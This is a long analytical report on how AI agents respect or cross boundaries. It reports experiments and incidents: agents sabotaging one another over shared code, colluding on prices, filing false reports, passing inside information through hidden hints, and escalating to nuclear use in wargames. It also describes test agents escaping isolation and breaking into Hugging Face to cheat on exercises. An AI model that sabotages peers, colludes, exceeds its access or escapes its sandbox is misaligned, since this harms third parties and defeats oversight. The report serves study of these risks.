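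Deleting the records would wrong Birch even if the port had left the database open to everyone, a case that a definition based on permissions alone would miss. Whether the flooding is wrongful depends on Alder's contract with the port and on the purpose of the flooding, since a rush of real orders differs from a rush of dummy jobs meant to block a competitor. Whether the persuasion is wrongful depends on whether Alder's agent lied and on what Birch had authorized its own agent to share. Even the price cut may be illegal in some countries if Alder dominates the market and sells at a loss to drive Birch out.

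| What Alder's agent does | Permissions | Information flow | Legal entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes Birch's records | Blocked, unless the port granted access | A crossing, if the records count as Birch's interior | Forbidden |
| Floods the queue | Allowed up to any quota | A crossing only if it disrupts Birch's agent directly | Depends on contract and purpose |
| Persuades Birch's agent to share data | Allowed | No crossing | Depends on honesty and on what Birch authorized |
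| Undercuts Birch's prices | Allowed | No crossing | Usually allowed |

Legal entitlement gives the most sensible answers here, but it depends on facts about purpose and honesty that a court may take months to establish. Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* explains that people can't write a contract for every situation, so they let shared culture fill the gaps. Shame and the fear that nobody will hire them again keep most people from exploiting those gaps. An AI agent may have no equivalent of shame, and might well send ten thousand jobs a second if nobody thought to prohibit it.

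The approaches work better together. The law can establish that the records belong to Birch, the port can set permissions to match, and auditors can look for information that leaks despite those permissions. This would handle the deletion well and the flooding acceptably.

### Persuasion and hidden messages

An agent can do a lot of harm with messages it is allowed to send. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI investment adviser had unfavorable inside information about Microsoft. It was not supposed to disclose this information, but it could talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the adviser mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader would only have found this odd, but another AI inferred the inside information and based its own advice on it.

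The whole exchange stayed within the permitted channel. Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude covert channels from their model. Critch's measure of exfiltration would also be zero, because the secret left through the AI's own actions. The port could reduce the risk by restricting agents to forms with a date, a price and a number of containers. Agents would then find it hard to pass hints about the weather, but the port would have little reason to use a language model.

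Manipulation raises the question of what consent means for a machine. Critch gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that exchange DNA. If one opens up and leaves the other free to decide to do the same, they cross a boundary without violating it. But in his formalism a decision rule is a function that predicts what the system does, and he stresses that a good prediction doesn't imply good decisions. Suppose Birch's agent hands over data whenever a message contains the word "urgent". That rule is easy to state, and Alder's agent can exploit it without violating it. Duettmann's account of voluntary action has the same weakness, because a tricked agent still acts on its own internal logic.

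Courts handle this by listing what spoils consent, such as lies and threats. One possible test for AI agents is whether a message would still work if the recipient knew why the sender sent it. A good offer would pass, while a fake emergency or a concealed instruction would fail. The test is too strict for ordinary bargaining, though, because a buyer who reveals the most it would pay will probably end up paying it.

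### Crowding

It is easy to condemn an agent that floods a queue on purpose. More often, many agents each use a little more than before. In a standard model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and take varying times, a job spends on average

1/(capacity − load)

in the system. With a capacity of 100 jobs a minute and a load of 80, that is a twentieth of a minute, or three seconds. If Alder raises its share of the load from 40 jobs to 59, the average rises to a full minute. Birch's jobs then take 20 times as long, although Birch is sending no more of them than before. The effect is the same if 19 other companies each add one job a minute, and none of them would have done noticeable harm alone.

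Pollution raises a similar problem. A norm that forbade any effect on a neighbor would forbid driving a car, but one that allowed every small effect would not limit their total. Societies therefore set thresholds. *7. Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of Duettmann's updated version, defends crude thresholds. Eighteen is the wrong age of consent for many individuals, but a more accurate standard would be more complicated and harder for people to follow.

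The port might give each company 45 jobs a minute. With both at their limit, the average job would take six seconds. This would probably work, but the limit of 45 determines each company's share, and no formula about information or references could have produced it. If a third company joins, the port will have to set the limits again.

### Unclaimed resources and unequal shares

A ban on taking what belongs to others doesn't cover unowned things. According to *7. Iterate the Game*, every right beyond control of one's own body is a convention, and people will soon have to invent new ones for dividing the resources of space. The same problem already arises with unregistered website names and new connections to a crowded power grid.

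Giving such things to whoever comes first is simple, but it encourages a wasteful race. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on the race. Two evenly matched parties will each spend 2.5, which together is half the value of the prize. With ten parties, the total rises to 9. They would all do better on average by dividing the prize beforehand, but a party that expects to win has little reason to agree. First come, first served would also favor fast AI systems over people almost every time.

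Where ownership is clear, the boundary affects every later bargain because it determines what each side keeps if talks fail. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can gain 20 units of computing power by pooling what they have, and they split the gain evenly. If Alder starts with 90 units and Birch with 10, they end up with 100 and 20. If each starts with 50, each ends up with 60. Both deals are voluntary and leave both companies better off, so a commitment to voluntary exchange can't determine which starting point was right.

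*7. Iterate the Game* recommends arrangements that future players will value more than a chance to overthrow them. This is sensible, but it does not lead to equal shares. Suppose Birch would have a 30% chance of winning a fight with Alder for all 120 units. Ignoring what the fight would destroy, fighting would be worth 36 units to Birch and 84 to Alder. Birch would rather fight than accept 20, and Alder would rather fight than accept an equal share of 60. Both would accept a division that gives each about what it could expect to win by force. Losses from fighting would widen the range of acceptable divisions, but a change in relative strength could still push the existing shares outside that range.

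### Which entities have boundaries at all

Boundaries are easier to specify for people because they have bodies and legal rights. For other minds, *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets and concludes that the boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes objects outside the individual. That may be a good description, but a norm based on it would have to protect too many parties. If an agent starts ten subagents, the norm could count them all as one protected system or as eleven. If it counts eleven, the agent could not stop its own subagents without violating the norm.

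Quotas also need to belong to companies, because agents can be copied. If the port gave every agent 45 jobs a minute, Alder could double its share by running a second copy. Permissions can follow the same principle. *AgentCap* ties each capability to an agent's lineage and session, so agents in unrelated sessions can't reuse it.

Alder and Birch might also license the same model. Critch discusses functional decision theory, in which an agent counts everything that runs its function as itself. Two such agents might see no boundary between them, and Birch's agent would not regard sending Birch's customer list to Alder's agent as disclosure, though Birch surely would. Critch observes that this theory moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space to a space of possible algorithms, rather than removing it.

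His own definition covers systems that keep themselves going. A computer worm, which copies itself between machines and hides from removal, arguably fits this definition better than a customer database, which makes no decisions. Antivirus software would then violate the worm's boundary. A more serious problem is that an owner who shuts down an AI agent interferes with its interior, so a norm that gave agents their own boundaries could protect a malfunctioning agent from its owner. For now, it seems safer to give boundaries to people and their organizations and to protect AI agents only as property. This would need to change if AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally.

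### Losing control without a crossing

Every definition in the table allows, or usually allows, Alder's price cuts. In 2021 Critch described how a long series of such moves could end in disaster. In his story, some companies automate their work and then their management, and outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and become too fast and complicated for people to understand or stop. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

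Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a more general argument in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". Economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to care what people want. This can happen without theft or hacking, through voluntary choices such as customers choosing lower prices and employers choosing cheaper workers.

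*7. Iterate the Game* accepts part of this picture. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while the galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Population can keep up with any growth that is physically possible, so Hanson expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence. The chapter replies that subsistence need not involve suffering, because unhappy minds have no obvious advantage at knowledge work, and that people who choose not to multiply could keep a surplus in "pockets" far larger than our world. But no one could force the much larger and faster-growing population outside these pockets to leave them alone, and they would last only as long as it did.

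The Foresight Institute chapter has a more hopeful answer. It treats civilization as a superintelligence that already serves human interests through voluntary cooperation, and proposes including AI systems in that cooperation. As long as none of them is dominant, each has reason to uphold the rules and keep the others in check. The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about why civilization has served people so far. Adding AI systems should do no harm if voluntary cooperation was enough. But if civilization also served people because they were indispensable, AI systems could keep one another in check and still have little use for us. Kulveit and colleagues have the stronger case here, since people with nothing to offer gain little from being free to trade.

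People could still live off what they own. If their share of all income fell from 60% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, their income would be about 17 times as high as before. But that is an average, and many people own almost nothing. Land would go to the highest bidder, and political influence may depend more on people's share of total income than on how much they receive.

A legal definition of boundaries could be extended to protect people more. Most countries already forbid selling one's vote or oneself into slavery, and they could also guarantee people a share of computing power that nobody may buy up. That share would have to come from someone who already owns computing power, and the owners could call taking it interference. An authority strong enough to take it would have to exist before people lost their influence. A rule protecting human bodies and what keeps them alive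 would forbid the last stage of Critch's story, though by then people might have lost the power to enforce it.

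## Controlled experiments: what AI agents do when their tasks collide

An AI agent may cross a boundary that stands in the way of its task, however carefully the developer defined it. Researchers can put agents into the same conflict repeatedly, change one detail, and read every command the agents type, which they can't do with a historical conflict such as the seizure of Crimea. In many of these experiments, the agents fight without being told to attack anyone, because their instructions cannot all be carried out.

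### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had conflicting tasks involving the same software. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran three copies of one model on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held the server code for an application, written in Python. Each copy was told to move this code to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and at the start none knew about the others. They had four hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment 120 times with each model. They based it on a similar situation they had seen among agents in real use.

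All the models tested quickly came to treat the other agents as hostile and began to sabotage them. Agents stopped one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised hostile code as someone else's, and the attacks became more aggressive over time. Nobody had set out to obstruct anyone. The agents had different orders, so they undid one another's work, and each agent that saw its work disappear inferred that it had an enemy.

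The researchers sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if every agent agreed to a solution. The rest never settled. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologized to each other in writing, removed their hostile code, explained the conflicting orders and asked a human to step in.

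Some truces came only after one agent had used force. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later let them back in. Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action faster without being reliably better at resolving the conflict. The truces are less reassuring because they sometimes depended on the winning agent choosing to restore the others' access.

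One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full control of the shared machine and could take away the other two agents' administrator rights. It recognized that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would make the software unusable. If permissions define the boundary, an agent with such rights can lock everyone else out without crossing it. The convention that intruders yield to owners would not have settled the conflict either, because all three agents had equally valid orders and none owned the program.

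In several runs, Mythos 5 agents devised a contest to choose an owner. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner. One agent, assigned to Rust, expected to do well and looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the code gracefully.

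They also gave up their users' instructions, and the value of their agreement depends on whether they had the authority to do so. If the three users were colleagues, the result was probably sensible, though a short conversation among them would have been a better way to settle it. If they were competitors, two of them would have lost a dispute they didn't know about, under rules that the winner's agent had helped to choose.

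Anthropic suspects that successful agents anticipate how others will react and are willing to stop and ask a human. Developers could presumably train agents to do both. But customers often buy agents so that they won't have to answer questions, and an agent that stops too readily would easily lose out to a more persistent one.

The three agents in each run were also copies of the same model. If one copy finds a truce acceptable, the others probably will too, so the 98% figure may overstate how well Mythos 5 would get along with another company's agent. An agent that gave way also lost only a programming task. Nobody has shown that the same model would agree to a truce if its user's business depended on winning.

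### Keeping apart, crowding and colluding

Strong boundaries can reduce conflict among agents by keeping them out of each other's way, but they can also reduce cooperation. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents running the two older models often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents combined most of their work, but largely because each agent kept to files it had written itself. Nobody had assigned them this division. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively on shared files and still combined most of what they wrote.

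A queue is harder to divide than a set of files. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, about 20,000 requests per job. This is the crowding problem from the freight port on a much larger scale. Each agent had a reason to ask more often once the others did, so the crowding could happen without any agent wishing the others harm.

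Similarity between agents makes such problems worse. When 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates, the agents talked, settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment. People would probably have defected at different times, and the first betrayal would have warned the rest. A norm among copies may therefore collapse without warning.

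Agents can also cooperate at the expense of third parties. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in charge of competing sellers with the same wholesale price and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny. The sellers avoided a price war, but their customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

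### A written ban and an enforced one

A ban on collusion is nearly the opposite of a non-interference norm, since it requires competitors to stop leaving each other alone. But it is still a useful test of how to get agents to obey a rule when they would gain by breaking it.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents ran firms that made the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make. The firms could earn more by dividing the market, with each largely leaving one product to the other. Some pairs had no rule against this, while others had a written ban in their instructions. For a third group, a separate program watched the published quantities and warned firms that seemed to be dividing the market. If they continued, it fined them between 35% and 100% of a round's profit and could suspend them for several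 rounds. The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 76,711 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% | 66,815 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 40 under the written ban, a difference that could easily be chance. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with the ban, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The fines reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

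Fines deter collusion if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain. If dividing the market brings an extra 100 and the program catches half of all cases, the penalty must be at least 200. In practice the threat alone wasn't enough, and the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, acting in 81 of the 90 runs.

These fines worked better than punishment did in the earlier simulation, where language models could pay to punish one another and cooperation didn't increase. That's possibly because a single authority imposed the fines, published its rules, told every firm its status in each round and explained how to regain good standing. The written ban gave no such feedback, so part of the improvement could come from the notices rather than the money.

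Enforcement was also easy because every quantity was public, whereas an agent that breaks into a competitor's system will usually try to hide it. The enforcement program looked for firms that specialized in one product and for products with a single dominant maker, and the researchers measured collusion in much the same way. Agents that learned to look less specialized would therefore have appeared to collude less, even if they had found another way to keep prices high. The fall in profits doesn't rule this out, because fines reduce profits too.

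Still, the comparison is a serious problem for any plan to secure AI boundaries by writing them into a model's instructions. It is weaker evidence about rules that a developer instills through training, because the experiment didn't test those.

### When competitors report each other

Often no central program sees everything, and enforcement has to rely on what agents report about each other. Long before language models could run a business, researchers studied sanctions among artificial agents that started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In a 2017 simulation from Google DeepMind, agents that could temporarily knock out rivals learned to drive them away from patches of apples, and the harvest was more unequal where walls made a patch easy to defend. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in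 artificial agents* (2022), Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let agents punish those that ate forbidden berries. A taboo on a harmless berry helped the group because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules.

Unlike those agents, which had to discover punishment for themselves, language models have learned about it from human writing, and some are good at abusing it.

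Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built three simulated environments. In one, marketing agents competed for votes on their social media posts. In another, chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose fish would run out if they caught too many. Each environment had rules based on real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, and agents could report violations. Half of the agents were bad. Some were made bad by training on bad medical advice and insecure code, unrelated to the environments. Others were instructed to win at all costs or, in the most explicit version, to use false reports against other agents.

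Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation. The agents trained on bad advice figured out on their own that they could remove competitors this way. Among marketers and chatbots, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, agents trained on bad advice reported mostly accurately, probably because a neighbor that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake. But when bad agents had instructions to win at all costs, they made so many false reports that most of the fishing companies had been removed within three rounds.

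Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. Having a small language model check each report before anyone was removed helped in nearly every case, but a liar whose report failed the check faced no penalty and could try again. The system could remove every agent whose report failed, but some of those would be honest agents that had made a mistake, so it seemed better to keep a record of how reliable each agent's reports had been.

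If the checker has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its reliability in the basic version is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts at 2/3. Reports from less reliable agents count for less, and the checker looks into an accusation only when the reports against an agent add up to enough. An agent can still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. With five of each, its reliability is 7/13, or 54%. In the escalating version, every further false report counts for more than the last:

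(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + ... + *f*)).

With *k* = 3, five true and five false reports leave the agent at 7/53, or about 13%. Each true report helps less as the agent makes more false ones.

The scores below measure how well each system removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. The bad agents in the first three columns were trained on bad advice, while those in the last were explicitly instructed to abuse reports.

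| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Also remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Weigh reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Same, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Removing false accusers works very well against agents that lie constantly, because their lies expose them. Among the ordinary chatbots, it did worse than chance because it removed too many honest agents. The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tried. It avoids the worst failures because a false report only reduces the accuser's influence instead of getting the accuser removed. The escalating version is a good choice for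 a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

The reliability score's main weakness is that it only works if agents keep their names. With *k* = 3, a new agent's first false report cuts its reliability from 2/3 to 1/3. An operator could restore the score by relaunching the agent as a newcomer, though this wasn't possible in the simulation. Starting newcomers at a low score would remove this advantage, but then honest newcomers would have trouble getting anyone to act on their reports. Attaching the score to the operator would probably work better. Agents currently enter the market "with no reputation to lose", as Anthropic puts it.

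A clever agent could also try to fool the checker directly. Anthropic tested a related skill by giving an agent four sources of information, one of which sometimes gave false information. The agent could identify the unreliable source by noticing contradictions, but nobody warned it to look for them. As the false information became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A strong model might make a decent judge, but using one to read every complaint on a large platform could be expensive.

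### Crises played by language models

Other researchers have asked language models to play governments. In one early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reported that all five models in a simulated wargame escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) matched three newer models against each other in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

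GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in open-ended crisis games, but used them in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack when it was close to defeat. A simulated accident turned the attack into all-out war. Its opponent had just cited GPT-5.2's past restraint as a reason to expect more restraint. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited that reputation. It may instead have changed course because it was about to lose, but the opponent was wrong to trust it in either case. Patell and Guest describe the same danger between states.

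Deadlines matter in simpler games too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave models a choice in each round between attacking and doing nothing. Mutual restraint was better than mutual attack, but a surprise attack was best. Any attack ended the game, so nobody could punish an attacker later, just as nobody could in Fearon's gunslinger example. Each version of the game ran 80 times.

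| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |

When agents know which round is last, attacking in that round has no later consequences for them. Since each can expect the others to attack then, they also have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

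Most of the increase in attacks from two agents to three may come from having one more possible attacker, without any agent becoming more fearful. If each agent had the same independent chance of attacking, adding a third would raise the chance of an attack from 65% to about 79%. The more interesting result is that attacks became much less common when agents could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding. The truces over Anthropic's shared program also depended on agents explaining themselves. An easy way to communicate may therefore be among the more useful things a shared system can provide, though the price-fixing shows that outsiders must be able to read the messages.

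It remains unclear whether models escalate by disposition or because of how researchers set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let the models set their own goals. The countries avoided war, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. The players used those weapons only when that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version had just a few runs, and the setup also differed from Payne's simulation by letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. But the result agrees with what happened to the agents rewriting one program. In both cases, the models were dangerous when someone gave them a goal that allowed no compromise with the other side.

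The wording of a scenario can restrain models as well as provoke them. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games, with roles for the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight became more escalatory when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation almost back to its usual level. This seems to conflict with the failure of the written ban on collusion. That ban may have failed because the agents in the market saw their profits after every round and could learn how much they gained by breaking it.

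A norm also requires parties to be fairly predictable, and language models often aren't. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, putting each question to them five times. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. That looks more like an idea of how North Korea behaves, which a model could have picked up from the news, than a fixed attitude to force.

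For these reasons, a peaceful simulation would be weak evidence that a model is safe to put in charge of anything. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models should be used as stress tests, which can expose failures but can't prove there are none. A model playing a president in a wargame also loses no real cities, and it may well recognize that it is in a game. Real leaders have been far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than most of these models were, and fear of the consequences is surely part of the reason.

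## Observation of deployed systems: do automated agents respect boundaries?

Websites have had a non-interference norm for machines since 1994, when early web engineers agreed on a way to turn away crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit and copy pages. Unlike the agents in a wargame, crawlers affect real website owners, and their visits leave records that outsiders can study.

### A sign without a fence

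Website owners use a text file called robots.txt, kept at a standard address on the site, to tell crawlers which pages they may or may not visit. Each entry applies either to a named crawler or, with an asterisk, to all crawlers. A newspaper could allow Google's search crawler but not GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the files in its sample contained only rules that applied to all crawlers. Crawlers are supposed to read the file before anything else on the site, but it can't stop one that ignores it.

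Search engines had good reasons to comply with robots.txt. They needed pages to index, and sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. A search engine that ignored the file could expect angry site owners to block it, and it had a well-known name to protect. Both sides also expected to deal with each other for years, a condition under which repeated games favor restraint.

AI has weakened this exchange. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, cites a Pew study of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of the visits that had one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, since summaries may appear for different kinds of questions. But a site that gets fewer visitors has less reason to let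 crawlers in. A company collecting training data also has less to lose if a site blocks it, because it may need each page only once.

Many site owners responded by changing their files. In April 2023, almost none of the text in several large training datasets came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. A year later, the restrictions covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

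Crawlers obey some robots.txt rules much more than others. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports how bots responded to increasingly strict versions of the file. AI search crawlers complied with a 30-second wait between pages about 90% of the time. Compliance fell to 67% when the file limited them to a small part of the site, and to 35% when it excluded them almost entirely. A crawler that visits only twice a day would meet the 30-second rule anyway, so the researchers also measured how bots behaved under a permissive file for comparison. Still, the pattern is not encouraging, because compliance was lowest where the file restricted crawlers the most.

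Other studies were more favorable to the big developers. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions*, earlier research found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, followed the file as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found major AI crawlers generally respected the file. These results can all be true, partly because the studies cover different bots and partly because crawlers identify themselves. An impostor that calls itself GPTBot and ignores the file makes OpenAI look less compliant than it is. A crawler that poses as an ordinary browser may not be counted.

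It is also unclear what a refusal covers. Some AI crawlers collect training data, others supply AI search engines, and others fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. A site owner may object to crawlers that collect training data but welcome those that fetch pages for users. As of September 2026, GPTBot was the AI crawler that sites most often refused by name and also the one they most often allowed by name. *terms.txt* interprets this as a sign that sites are using robots.txt in place of a negotiation that the file can't support.

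### Locks, passports and prices

Some website owners no longer rely on crawlers to comply voluntarily with their requests. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. It also started testing a system that lets owners charge crawlers for each page.

Site owners who want to block or charge a crawler have to know whose it is. Cloudflare and others have therefore promoted signed identities. A bot's operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so a site can check that the request comes from that operator. This prevents bots from impersonating another operator's bot, but a bot can still leave out the signature and pretend to be a person. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing roughly that on sites that had refused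 its crawlers. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

Payment could make owners more willing to give machines access, and *terms.txt* proposes a protocol for both consent and compensation. But payment would also turn access from a question of rights into one of bargaining power. Cloudflare says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. A site that consents under those conditions gets little in return.

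### Does the customer's permission count?

Unlike a crawler, which normally visits pages that anyone can see, a shopping agent may log in to its user's account. Perplexity's agent can buy things on Amazon this way. Amazon objected, and the dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon sued under computer hacking laws. Customers had agreed to let the agent into their accounts but Amazon had refused, so the courts had to decide whose decision mattered.

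In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's platform, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out that order on August 4. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* explains that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of those laws. They also said a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a "nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On September 10 the court left its decision in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

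*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's site through the agent. On that view, Perplexity didn't need Amazon's permission because it never accessed the site, so the court did not exactly rank the customer's consent above Amazon's refusal. The result is close to the delegation principle, under which people may access online services through agents they have authorized.

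Rijo seems to go too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. The ruling concerned a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case, and courts elsewhere in the country can disagree. A company that can't use a hacking law to keep an agent out may still try to detect and block it, or forbid its use in the terms customers accept.

The reasoning that the user is the one entering a system works best when an agent does what its user asked, inside the user's own account. The same reasoning might make the user responsible when the agent accesses someone else's records, even though few users could foresee or prevent that. In the most serious intrusions of 2026, nobody had asked the agents to enter the systems they broke into.

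### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened. The agents were working on hacking exercises inside isolated virtual computers, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. They were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet, but they improvised a message board and found a way online. Looking for answers to the exercises, they entered an application run by another company's customer, and then Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

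The agents were trying to cheat on exercises that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident were among these 198. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. The intrusion did not improve their scores. These agents became dangerous when their instructions left them no acceptable way to stop, as did the agents ordered to rewrite one program in different languages.

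The agents respected some boundaries, mostly each other's. When one agent told the group to hold off while it prepared to copy a dataset, others decided to wait for its permission. One of them had just noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Goettlich described much the same arrangement among colonial powers as an etiquette of thieves, in which they showed courtesy to peers but not to outsiders. The courtesy was unreliable here too, since one group complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

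The agents also accepted permission from peers who had no right to give it. One stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. A rule against interference did influence individual agents, but it did not control the group. Some agents left the group on ethical grounds, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

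Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an AI system had carried out the attack, that it didn't know which model was involved, and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. During the investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyze the attack records because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines. This model helped the company do in hours what would usually take days.

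OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the company and the public on July 21. It could have acted sooner, because an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. OpenAI later found that monitors it already used elsewhere, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

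OpenAI imposed most of the consequences on itself. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. These steps delayed its research at significant expense. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, and his company joined OpenAI's program for cyber defenders. Hugging Face depends on the same industry as OpenAI, so it had reasons to settle for cooperation, though cooperating may also have been the most useful response.

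### The Medicare portal

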